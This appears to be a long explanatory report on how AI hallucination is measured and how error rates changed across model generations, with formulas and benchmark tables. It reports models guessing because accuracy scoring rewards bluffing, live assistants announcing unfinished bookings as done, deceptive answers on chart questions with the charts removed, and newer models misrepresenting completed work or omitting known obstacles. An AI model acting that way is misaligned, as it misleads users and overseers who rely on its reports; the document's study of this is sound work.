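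Performance depends heavily on the setting. In home and surveillance footage, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56.2% of dangerous videos and gave false alarms in 22.7% of safe ones. In driving footage, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a fall or an open flame looks unusual in a home, whereas ordinary traffic looks much like traffic just before a crash. Claude averaged 38.9 false warnings per safe driving clip, so many that a driver would soon ignore it or switch it off.

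The test also didn't count processing time, because the video paused until the model had responded. Among first warnings that came after the danger appeared and before the accident, the median left 1.7 seconds to act. The fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds to process each short segment of video. With that delay, a typical warning would arrive nearly two seconds after the accident. Faster models may have narrowed the gap since these measurements were made in May, but a warning about the cyclist would have to arrive in well under 1.5 seconds.

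### Announcing work that isn't finished

A live model can also make errors when it delegates a task. Suppose the cook asks a voice assistant to book a gas engineer for Tuesday, and the live model delegates the job. If the cook asks "Is that sorted?" before the booking is made, the honest answer is "not yet". But in ordinary text, "I'm booking that now" is often followed by "all done", so a live model that relies on that pattern could confirm a booking that doesn't exist. This is less likely in a typical written exchange, because the model waits for the result before it replies.

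The cook might also say, "Actually, make it Thursday," after the stronger model has started. Unless the system passes on the change, the result will be for Tuesday, and the live model will have to detect that it no longer matches the request.

It is unclear how often either error happens. OpenAI describes tests of completed tasks, tool use, turn-taking and speed of reply, but none specifically of results announced too early. Developers could check for this themselves, because their software already keeps an identifier for each delegated request and could compare the live model's speech with the list of jobs still running.

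### What a faster answer costs

Someone on a phone call expects a reply in about a second, which leaves a model little time to reason. How much this hurts performance is fairly easy to see in Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, because developers can choose how much it reasons. The table compares its settings on Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning about recordings, and on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model follows instructions and stays consistent over a long spoken conversation. Google also published the Audio MultiChallenge comparison for an older model.

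| Model and test | Minimal thinking | High thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Big Bench Audio | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Audio MultiChallenge | 26.8% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, Audio MultiChallenge | 13.9% | 21.5% |

On Big Bench Audio, the model failed 29.5% of questions at the faster setting and 4.1% when it took two seconds longer. On Audio MultiChallenge, the newer model did better with minimal thinking than the older one did with high thinking. Better models can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost by answering faster, but the faster setting was clearly worse in both generations. Neither test involves live video.

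Song and colleagues found a similar trade-off with video. When Qwen3-VL-8B used the last 256 frames instead of 16, its overall and silence scores rose by four to six points, but its median time per decision rose from 0.48 to 4.1 seconds. Giving Claude Sonnet 5 tools and time to use them roughly tripled its silence score on the same tasks, but each decision took about half a minute, which is too long to warn someone before water boils over.

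Delegation is meant to avoid this choice, and the gains can be very large. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly answered 75.2% of questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 84.2% and 45.3%. OpenAI ran both tests and compared GPT-Live only with its own older product. Much of the improvement probably comes from GPT-5.5, which did the delegated work.

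The same article concludes that GPT-Live never has to choose between answering quickly and thinking hard, which is roughly true when the user can wait, as when a cook wants a restaurant recommendation and is happy to chat in the meantime. But a cook who asks about the gas and hears "let me check" still doesn't have an answer. OpenAI's launch figures didn't include how long that answer takes.

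## How hallucination is scored, and how scoring rewards guessing

GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% on BrowseComp, so it failed to answer about a quarter of the questions correctly. The score doesn't show whether it gave wrong answers to those questions or admitted that it had found nothing. Someone listening to a voice assistant needs to know which it did, so researchers who measure hallucination count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

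### Several rates from the same answers

Written as formulas, accuracy, error rate and hallucination rate are:

accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

error rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, the rate was 75 ÷ (75 + 1) = 99% for o4-mini and 26 ÷ (26 + 52) = 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

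A user who has just received an answer may care more about a fourth figure, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model answered. The SimpleQA accuracy and error rates in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The other three columns follow from them, allowing for rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
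| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |

The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, abstains often and has one of the lowest hallucination rates. But it gets few questions right, and about three quarters of the answers it gives are wrong, nearly the same share as for o4-mini. When gpt-5-thinking doesn't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, yet its answers are right more often than those of any other model in the table.

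### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that uses the third formula is *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or removed any that were ambiguous. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

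Models answer from memory, without web search. The instructions tell them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is graded as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

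With partial answers included, the formulas become:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + abstentions)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Both formulas treat a vague but accurate answer like an abstention. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones.

In the table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

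| Model (2025) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, with 39% of its answers correct. Its hallucination rate depended only on the other 61% of the questions, most of which it answered wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly but still beat GPT-5 on the index, because it usually declined when it didn't know the answer. Different models still lead on the two measures in the current version, with Claude Fable 5.2 highest on accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon lowest on hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

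A model can also have a high hallucination rate but make few errors. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrong on the other 10. Its error rate is 10% and its hallucination rate is 100%. A second model gets 30 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 60. Its error rate is also 10%, but its hallucination rate is 14%.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score zero on the index and would have come fourth out of the 36 they tested. They also note that questions written by GPT-5 may suit GPT-5's own family of models.

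### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A SimpleQA answer contains a single claim, but an explanation of how to treat a burn might contain 20. If each of n claims has an independent chance p of being false, the chance that they are all true is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is therefore:

P(error in answer) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 claims has a 64% chance. A developer whose model writes 50-claim answers could truthfully report an error rate of either 2% of claims or 64% of answers.

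In practice, errors often cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name might get ten claims wrong in one biography and none in the next. If each answer contains ten claims and 2% of all claims are false, the share of answers with an error could be between 2% and 20%. It is 2% if every claim in the affected answers is false, and 20% if no answer contains more than one error.

OpenAI reported both kinds of figure for GPT-5 on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. The formula predicts the opposite pattern. If p falls by 65% and n stays the same, the share of answers with an error should fall by less than 65%, because an answer that goes from three errors to one still counts as having an error.

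Something else must have changed too. Major errors may have fallen faster than minor ones, which only the figure for claims includes. The newer model may also have made fewer claims per answer, or its errors may have been concentrated in fewer answers.

### When the grader is a model

Checking every claim in thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a language model do it. For the ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI used a model with web access. People who checked a sample of claims agreed with the model about 75% of the time. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

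The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If people judged 10% of the claims false, a useless grader that called every claim true would agree with them 90% of the time.

Grading mistakes also matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10% of true claims and misses 10% of false ones. If 20% of a model's claims are false, the grader will report an error rate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. If only 5% are false, it will report 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%. The real rate has fallen by three quarters, but the reported rate has fallen by less than half, because most of the claims the grader now flags are true.

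A grader can make systematic errors as well as random ones. In another set of tests, OpenAI used o3 to list the claims in each answer, including o3's own answers, and check them online in groups of ten. If o3 misreads a source when writing an answer, it may well misread it again when checking one. According to OpenAI's preprint on hallucination, model graders also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

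Grading is easier when there is a reference answer to compare with, as in AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it matched human graders better than the three other models they tried, though it is also one of the models they tested on the benchmark. Changes in grading can still shift scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, including AA-Omniscience, it reported that more robust grading had slightly raised overall scores.

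The choice of questions can distort a comparison even if the grading is perfect. A test set built from answers that users complained about focuses on errors that bothered real people. But suppose an old model and a new one each get a random tenth of all questions wrong. On a set made from complaints about the old model, the old model will be wrong every time and the new one about a tenth of the time. The new model will appear to have eliminated 90% of errors without being any better. Koenecke and colleagues' comparison of Whisper with other speech recognisers had the same flaw, because it used recordings on which Whisper had already failed.

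To avoid this, a developer can sample conversations at random or include complaints about both models. Random sampling is safer because complaints leave out errors that users didn't notice.

### Why models guess

In a 2025 preprint, revised and published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why models hallucinate. Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

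Birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn, as spelling does. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once. According to an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from the data. A model that imitates its training text will still state a date for those people, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if everything in the training data is true. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because those appear many times in the data.

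This is a special case of a more general result, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and use the probability a model gives each statement to classify it as valid or not. Leaving out two terms that are usually small, the result is:

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies

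If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it can't reliably write true ones. One of the small terms in the bound measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text, so the bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining. Later training can break the bound by teaching the model to abstain. Hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" will never hallucinate.

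Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because developers score them mainly on accuracy, which rewards even a wild guess more than abstaining. The researchers examined ten benchmarks that were popular or used in influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate answers out of ten. Under its guidelines, an unhelpful answer gets three or four points and a fair one with problems such as hallucinations gets five or six, so "I don't know" might score lower than a made-up answer.

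This shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how strongly they respond to it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was two points less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so it doesn't decide which models to release on accuracy scores alone.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to take away points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability q can expect:

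expected score = q − (1 − q) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when q > L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence level t, set L ÷ (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three, and 90% requires nine. (The preprint mistakenly gives two points for 75%.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the score is ordinary accuracy.

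With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 on the SimpleQA figures and o4-mini would score 24 − 75 = −51. Both scores are below the zero a model would get by declining to answer every question. Without a penalty, o4-mini, the older model, leads by two points, but it stays ahead only if the penalty is below about 0.04.

AA-Omniscience's index also uses a penalty of one point, so its threshold is 50%. Jackson and colleagues have suggested a penalty of half a point for a future version, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

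The incentive to guess is harder to work out when a leaderboard combines several measures. In Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%, according to Raschka. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong, and abstains on 250. Turning one abstention into a right answer raises its overall score by about 0.005 points, while turning it into a wrong one lowers the score by 0.010. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right, even though accuracy has twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate.

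Exams such as the American SAT used to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues build on this idea by proposing that testers state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it isn't. They also propose adding penalties to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

### Does it work?

Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. They also added a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table shows average points per question.

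| Model | Accuracy, without check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1, not stated, without check | Penalty of 1, stated, without check | Penalty of 1, stated, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

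The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every model's score when wrong answers were penalized. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, especially GPT-5 and Grok 4, but all four models remained overconfident. Without the check, they all had negative scores under a stated penalty of three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

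The researchers also report that the check helped slightly when they told the models that errors carried no penalty, but for that test they had changed it to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining. The result shows that a second attempt helps, and doesn't mean that abstaining has no downside.

Kalai and colleagues raise some of the objections to this proposal themselves. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model might learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions penalties. The right threshold also depends on the harm an error could do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually harmless, but inventing the maximum load of a lift could kill someone. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also provides no category for hedged answers such as "I think it's Tuesday, but check", which are often the most useful. With a penalty of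 nine points, a model that is 85% sure should abstain, though many users would rather hear its best guess with a warning.

This experiment changed the instructions given to finished models. Evidence about training models to abstain is more indirect. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks in training, such as questions about an image that wasn't there, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. On a test of questions about charts with the charts removed, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. But that test closely resembles the training, and gpt-5-thinking improved less on AbstentionBench, a broader test of questions that have no proper answer. There, o3 correctly abstained on 44% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking on 53%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain all of the improvement.

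Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled result in *OmniHallu*. They trained a small model to judge whether claims about pictures, video and sound were supported, or to abstain and pass the claim to a panel of larger models. Part of its reward penalised overconfidence when the panel's evidence conflicted. Removing this penalty raised the model's calibration error, which measures the gap between its confidence and how often it was right, from 0.042 to 0.154. It also slightly lowered the model's score for detecting hallucinations, from 78.9 to 77.1. Here the penalty improved calibration without reducing accuracy, but it might work less well for a chatbot answering open questions than for a model checking claims.

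### Scoring what models see and hear

Many tests of perception ask yes-or-no questions. An early example is POPE, from 2023, which asks whether a particular object is in a picture. When half the right answers are "yes", a model that ignores the picture will score 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy will be:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

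By this formula, PandaGPT's 61.3% on AVHBench's questions about sounds means it knew the answer only about 23% of the time. A model that scored 61% on SimpleQA would have known the answer far more often, because blind guesses almost never succeed there.

Many models lean towards "yes" rather than guessing at random. On the CMM clips that test whether a model infers one sound from another, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered yes for 94.0% of the sounds that were present and no for only 14.5% of those that were absent. Its overall accuracy of 54%, the average of the two, doesn't show that it answered yes about 90% of the time, so it is important to report the two figures separately.

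Yes-or-no tests usually don't let a model decline to answer, so they can't show whether it would do so when it hadn't heard clearly. They also cover only the objects and sounds the tester thought to ask about. If a model invents a kettle when describing a kitchen, a test with no question about kettles won't detect it.

Yang and colleagues instead check every claim in a description. Their benchmark has 10,000 examples. In 60% of them, a model describes a picture, video or sound; in the rest, it generates one from a written prompt. GPT-4.1 splits the text into single claims, such as "a dog is at the gate" and "the dog is brown". Three trained annotators check the split and label each claim as hallucinated or not, and the researchers keep an example only if all three agree.

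This removed about 24% of the examples, presumably including many of the hardest. Before that step, agreement ranged from 0.83 for sound to 0.89 for pictures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers report hallucinations in 39.2% of the descriptions, which averaged about 4.5 claims each. If errors were independent, the formula for long answers would give a rate of about 10.5% per claim. Neither figure estimates how often people encounter hallucinations, because the researchers balanced the set by type of error and used fairly old models.

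Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector that combines several models, and its scores show how far model graders can replace people. The scores, out of 100, measure how well it identifies both hallucinated and accurate claims. It scored 83.0 for descriptions of pictures, 77.1 for video and 74.1 for sound. When it judged whole descriptions without splitting them into claims, its score for pictures fell to 75.0. The score for sound may be lower partly because the detector used much smaller models for sound.

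The benchmark tests video and sound separately, so it can't detect when a model reports barking because it sees a dog. It also doesn't count omissions, which gives an advantage to models that say very little.

### Which figures can be compared

Two hallucination rates can be compared directly if they use the same formula, questions and grader, and if the models had the same instructions and access to search. Readers can't convert between formulas from the error rate alone, but they can if the developer also publishes accuracy, because subtracting both from 100% gives the share of abstentions and partial answers.

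Hallucination rates from different sources are easy to misread. OpenAI's system card reports a 26% hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, and Jackson and colleagues report the same rate for Claude 4.5 Haiku on AA-Omniscience. But the two sources use different formulas, and by Jackson and colleagues' formula, the OpenAI model's rate would be 33%. Even this difference doesn't show that Claude is more cautious, because the two tests used different questions and instructions.

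Comparing scores from different versions of a test can also mislead. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models hadn't changed. A comparison between an old model and a new one is fair only if both were tested on the same version.

A percentage reduction, such as OpenAI's 65% fewer false claims, applies only to the two models compared and the prompts used. Multiplying reductions from successive releases would give a reliable total only if each developer had kept the prompts and the grader the same. Reductions also don't show how many errors remain, since a 65% fall could take the error rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

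For perception, a yes-or-no score can't be converted into a hallucination rate per claim, because it measures answers to questions a tester chose rather than the claims a model makes in open-ended responses.

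## What the figures show from one model generation to the next

Newer models don't always make fewer factual errors than the ones they replace. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 as a successor to o1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a question before answering. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives both models' results on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people. The last row below is calculated from the other two, assuming that the models declined to answer the remaining questions.

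| PersonQA | o1 | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 47% | 59% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% |
| Abstained | 37% | 8% |

Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would have scored 31 and o3 would have scored 26. A user who had no way to check the answers was therefore arguably better off with the older model, o1.

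### From GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI reported a much better result in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 as a family of models and OpenAI paired each one with the model it replaced. The model gpt-5-main, which replies without reasoning first, took over from GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking took over from o3. These are the results on prompts typical of ChatGPT, with web browsing on:

| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
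| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims with an error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same error rates, so reasoning before answering did not make o3 noticeably more reliable on these prompts. In the GPT-5 family, the reasoning model's error rate was less than half the faster model's on both measures.

The next release, GPT-5.1 Thinking, made more errors than GPT-5 Thinking, according to the AI news site aigazine, which took its figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that were wrong rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, then fell to 0.8% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of answers with a major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. GPT-5.2 therefore had 34% fewer such answers than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5.

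GPT-5 Thinking appears in both sets of results with different figures. Its share of false claims is 4.5% in the first set and 1.1% in the second, while its share of answers with a major error is 4.8% in the first and 7.3% in the second. OpenAI presumably changed the prompts, the grading or the way it counts claims. Models can be compared within each set, but the two sets can't be joined into one series.

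OpenAI's later comparisons use yet other prompts. According to OpenAI figures listed in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on conversations in which users had reported a factual error.

OpenAI published two results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a month apart, that sound very different. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged, and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. In August, OpenAI updated Sol for ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026), OpenAI found that answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

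The August comparison used an updated model and a faster, probably weaker baseline. The update also made answers shorter, which lowers the share of answers with an error even if each claim is no more reliable. For example, if 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 10 lowers its chance of containing an error from 33% to 18%. Shorter answers alone could therefore account for much of the 68%.

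The July card also includes a test closer to everyday use. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow this, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final reply. Another model then labelled problems in the replies. Sol concealed its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented the work it had completed about 30% less often.

Fabricated facts seem to have become slightly more common, since OpenAI refers to "the increases", though it plays them down by noting that such errors are very rare overall and that its judge is less precise about them. When OpenAI checked this method against real use of GPT-5.5, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method is therefore too imprecise to determine whether Sol fabricates facts more or less often than its predecessor, but unlike the flagged conversations, the sample was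 not chosen for its errors.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI again used conversations that users had flagged. It counted how often a model's new answer contained any factual error and how often the answer repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones.

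OpenAI selected conversations that are especially prone to hallucination, and it expects these error rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use. The comparison may also favour Astra, because a set built from complaints about earlier models may include Sol's known failures but none of Astra's. The count of repeated errors is more susceptible to this bias, since a model is quite likely to make the same mistake twice.

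OpenAI used this test again in both of its October publications on smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test is the closest to a running series among OpenAI's factual tests, but only if the conversations and the grader stay the same from card to card.

A second hallucination figure for Astra has had more attention. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. This test probably measures false claims about the model's own abilities rather than about the world. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the announcement's text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. The benchmark scores differ by a similar factor, 2.9. If these are the same test,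 a typical error would be a model claiming that it can send an email when it has no such tool.

The published figures also changed on the day of the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate fell from 4.2% in the early afternoon to 2% by 5:20 p.m., and Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Sol's rate went from 2.9 times Astra's to 4.7 times. Both rates had returned to their original values by the next evening.

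OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". That matters little for a score of 50% but a great deal for a score of 4%. For a test with n questions and an error rate of p, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 4.2%, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points with 500 questions and 0.6 with 5,000. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't calculate the margin.

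OpenAI released its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which shows a clear reversal on one test. The test gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is broken, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), the failure rate then rose from 7.58% for GPT-6 Astra to 23.00% for GPT-6.2 Astra when developers called the model directly. OpenAI updated some of these tests in late September, so the two comparisons may not use the same version.

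Summarizing the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that, in a related change, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### AA-Omniscience in November 2026

AA-Omniscience makes it possible to compare companies, because Artificial Analysis asks every model the same questions, without web search. 凤凰网 lists hallucination rates for five models on version 1.1 of the test. Converting these to error rates requires each model's accuracy:

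error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The last two columns show what the error rate would be at two assumed levels of accuracy.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Error rate if 40% are right | Error rate if 60% are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 35% | 24% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% | 5% | 3% |

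Artificial Analysis' own page gives Carbon the lowest hallucination rate, so the page may predate the result for Hydrogen. The table has no figure for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test.

Whatever its accuracy, Carbon can't have answered more than 11% of all questions wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra would need to get at least 81% of the questions right to match that. This is very unlikely, because even the best models got only about half right a year earlier, and Artificial Analysis has since removed easy questions from the test. So Carbon almost certainly makes fewer errors. It may also answer far fewer questions, but its hallucination rate doesn't show how many.

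The rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret. If both models got half the questions right, the error rate rose from 25% to 29.5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra instead got 58% right, the error rate stayed the same, because the model had fewer questions left to get wrong. The error rate rose unless the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly fell by at least 15%. In either case, when the newer model doesn't answer correctly, it is more likely than its predecessor to give a wrong answer.

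Over a longer period, both companies' rates have fallen. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, with a little over half its answers right. This gives an error rate of about 41%, compared with at most 11% for Carbon a year later. OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 50% for GPT-6 Astra, then rose again.

These comparisons span a change in the test's version, which affects hallucination rates less than other scores. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, gets 250 wrong and abstains on 250. Its hallucination rate is 50% (250 of the 500 it didn't get right) and its error rate is 25% (250 of all 1,000). If the testers remove 200 questions that it got right, its hallucination rate is still 50%, but its error rate rises to 31%. Removing easy questions therefore can't explain a fall in the hallucination rate from 88% to 11%,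 though changes to the grading could have contributed.

### Knowledge, abstention, search and reasoning

Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so any fall in the error rate equals the rise in right answers plus the rise in abstentions. The table splits three changes this way, in percentage points.

| Change of model | Fall in error rate | From more right answers | From more abstentions |
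| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 to o3, PersonQA | −17 | 12 | −29 |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking, SimpleQA | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 49 | −2 | 51 |

On short questions, almost all of GPT-5's improvement over its predecessors came from declining to answer. That can't fully explain the improvement on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, where gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer false claims than o3. A model writing a longer answer has more ways to avoid an error, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or looking it up.

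OpenAI compared the two models on long factual answers with browsing on and with it off. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, so better use of web search doesn't explain the difference. Search probably lowers both models' error rates.

The same check isn't possible for later OpenAI releases. The flagged conversations come from ChatGPT, and the published results don't show how much of the improvement came from knowledge, abstention or search. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AA-Omniscience and on the broken search tool suggest that a model can do well in a product with working search and still guess freely without it. This is a problem for anyone whose connection fails or whose app has no search.

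The effect of longer reasoning is easier to isolate, because OpenAI now tests the same model at several levels of effort. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations was especially large at very low reasoning settings. One explanation is that a model can catch some of its own mistakes when it has time to reason, which helps the weaker model more. Astra seems to need less reasoning to avoid those mistakes.

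The improvement at low reasoning settings probably affects the most people. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those settings account for the vast majority of use. Live conversation also leaves a model little time to reason.

OpenAI found that the larger GPT-5.6 models tended to be more factually reliable than the smaller ones. A possible explanation is that rare facts are the hardest to learn and larger models can store more of them, but OpenAI didn't test this.

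### Invented sights and sounds

No such series seems to exist for perceptual hallucination in omni-modal models. The tests in the vision sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards combine images with forbidden requests and check whether the reply is safe, so a model could pass all of them and still describe objects that aren't in the picture.

OpenAI's test with the charts removed is the clearest comparison between two generations of models from one developer. In that test, gpt-5-thinking gave far fewer deceptive answers than o3. But OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar tasks, and noticing that an image is missing is much easier than reading one correctly.

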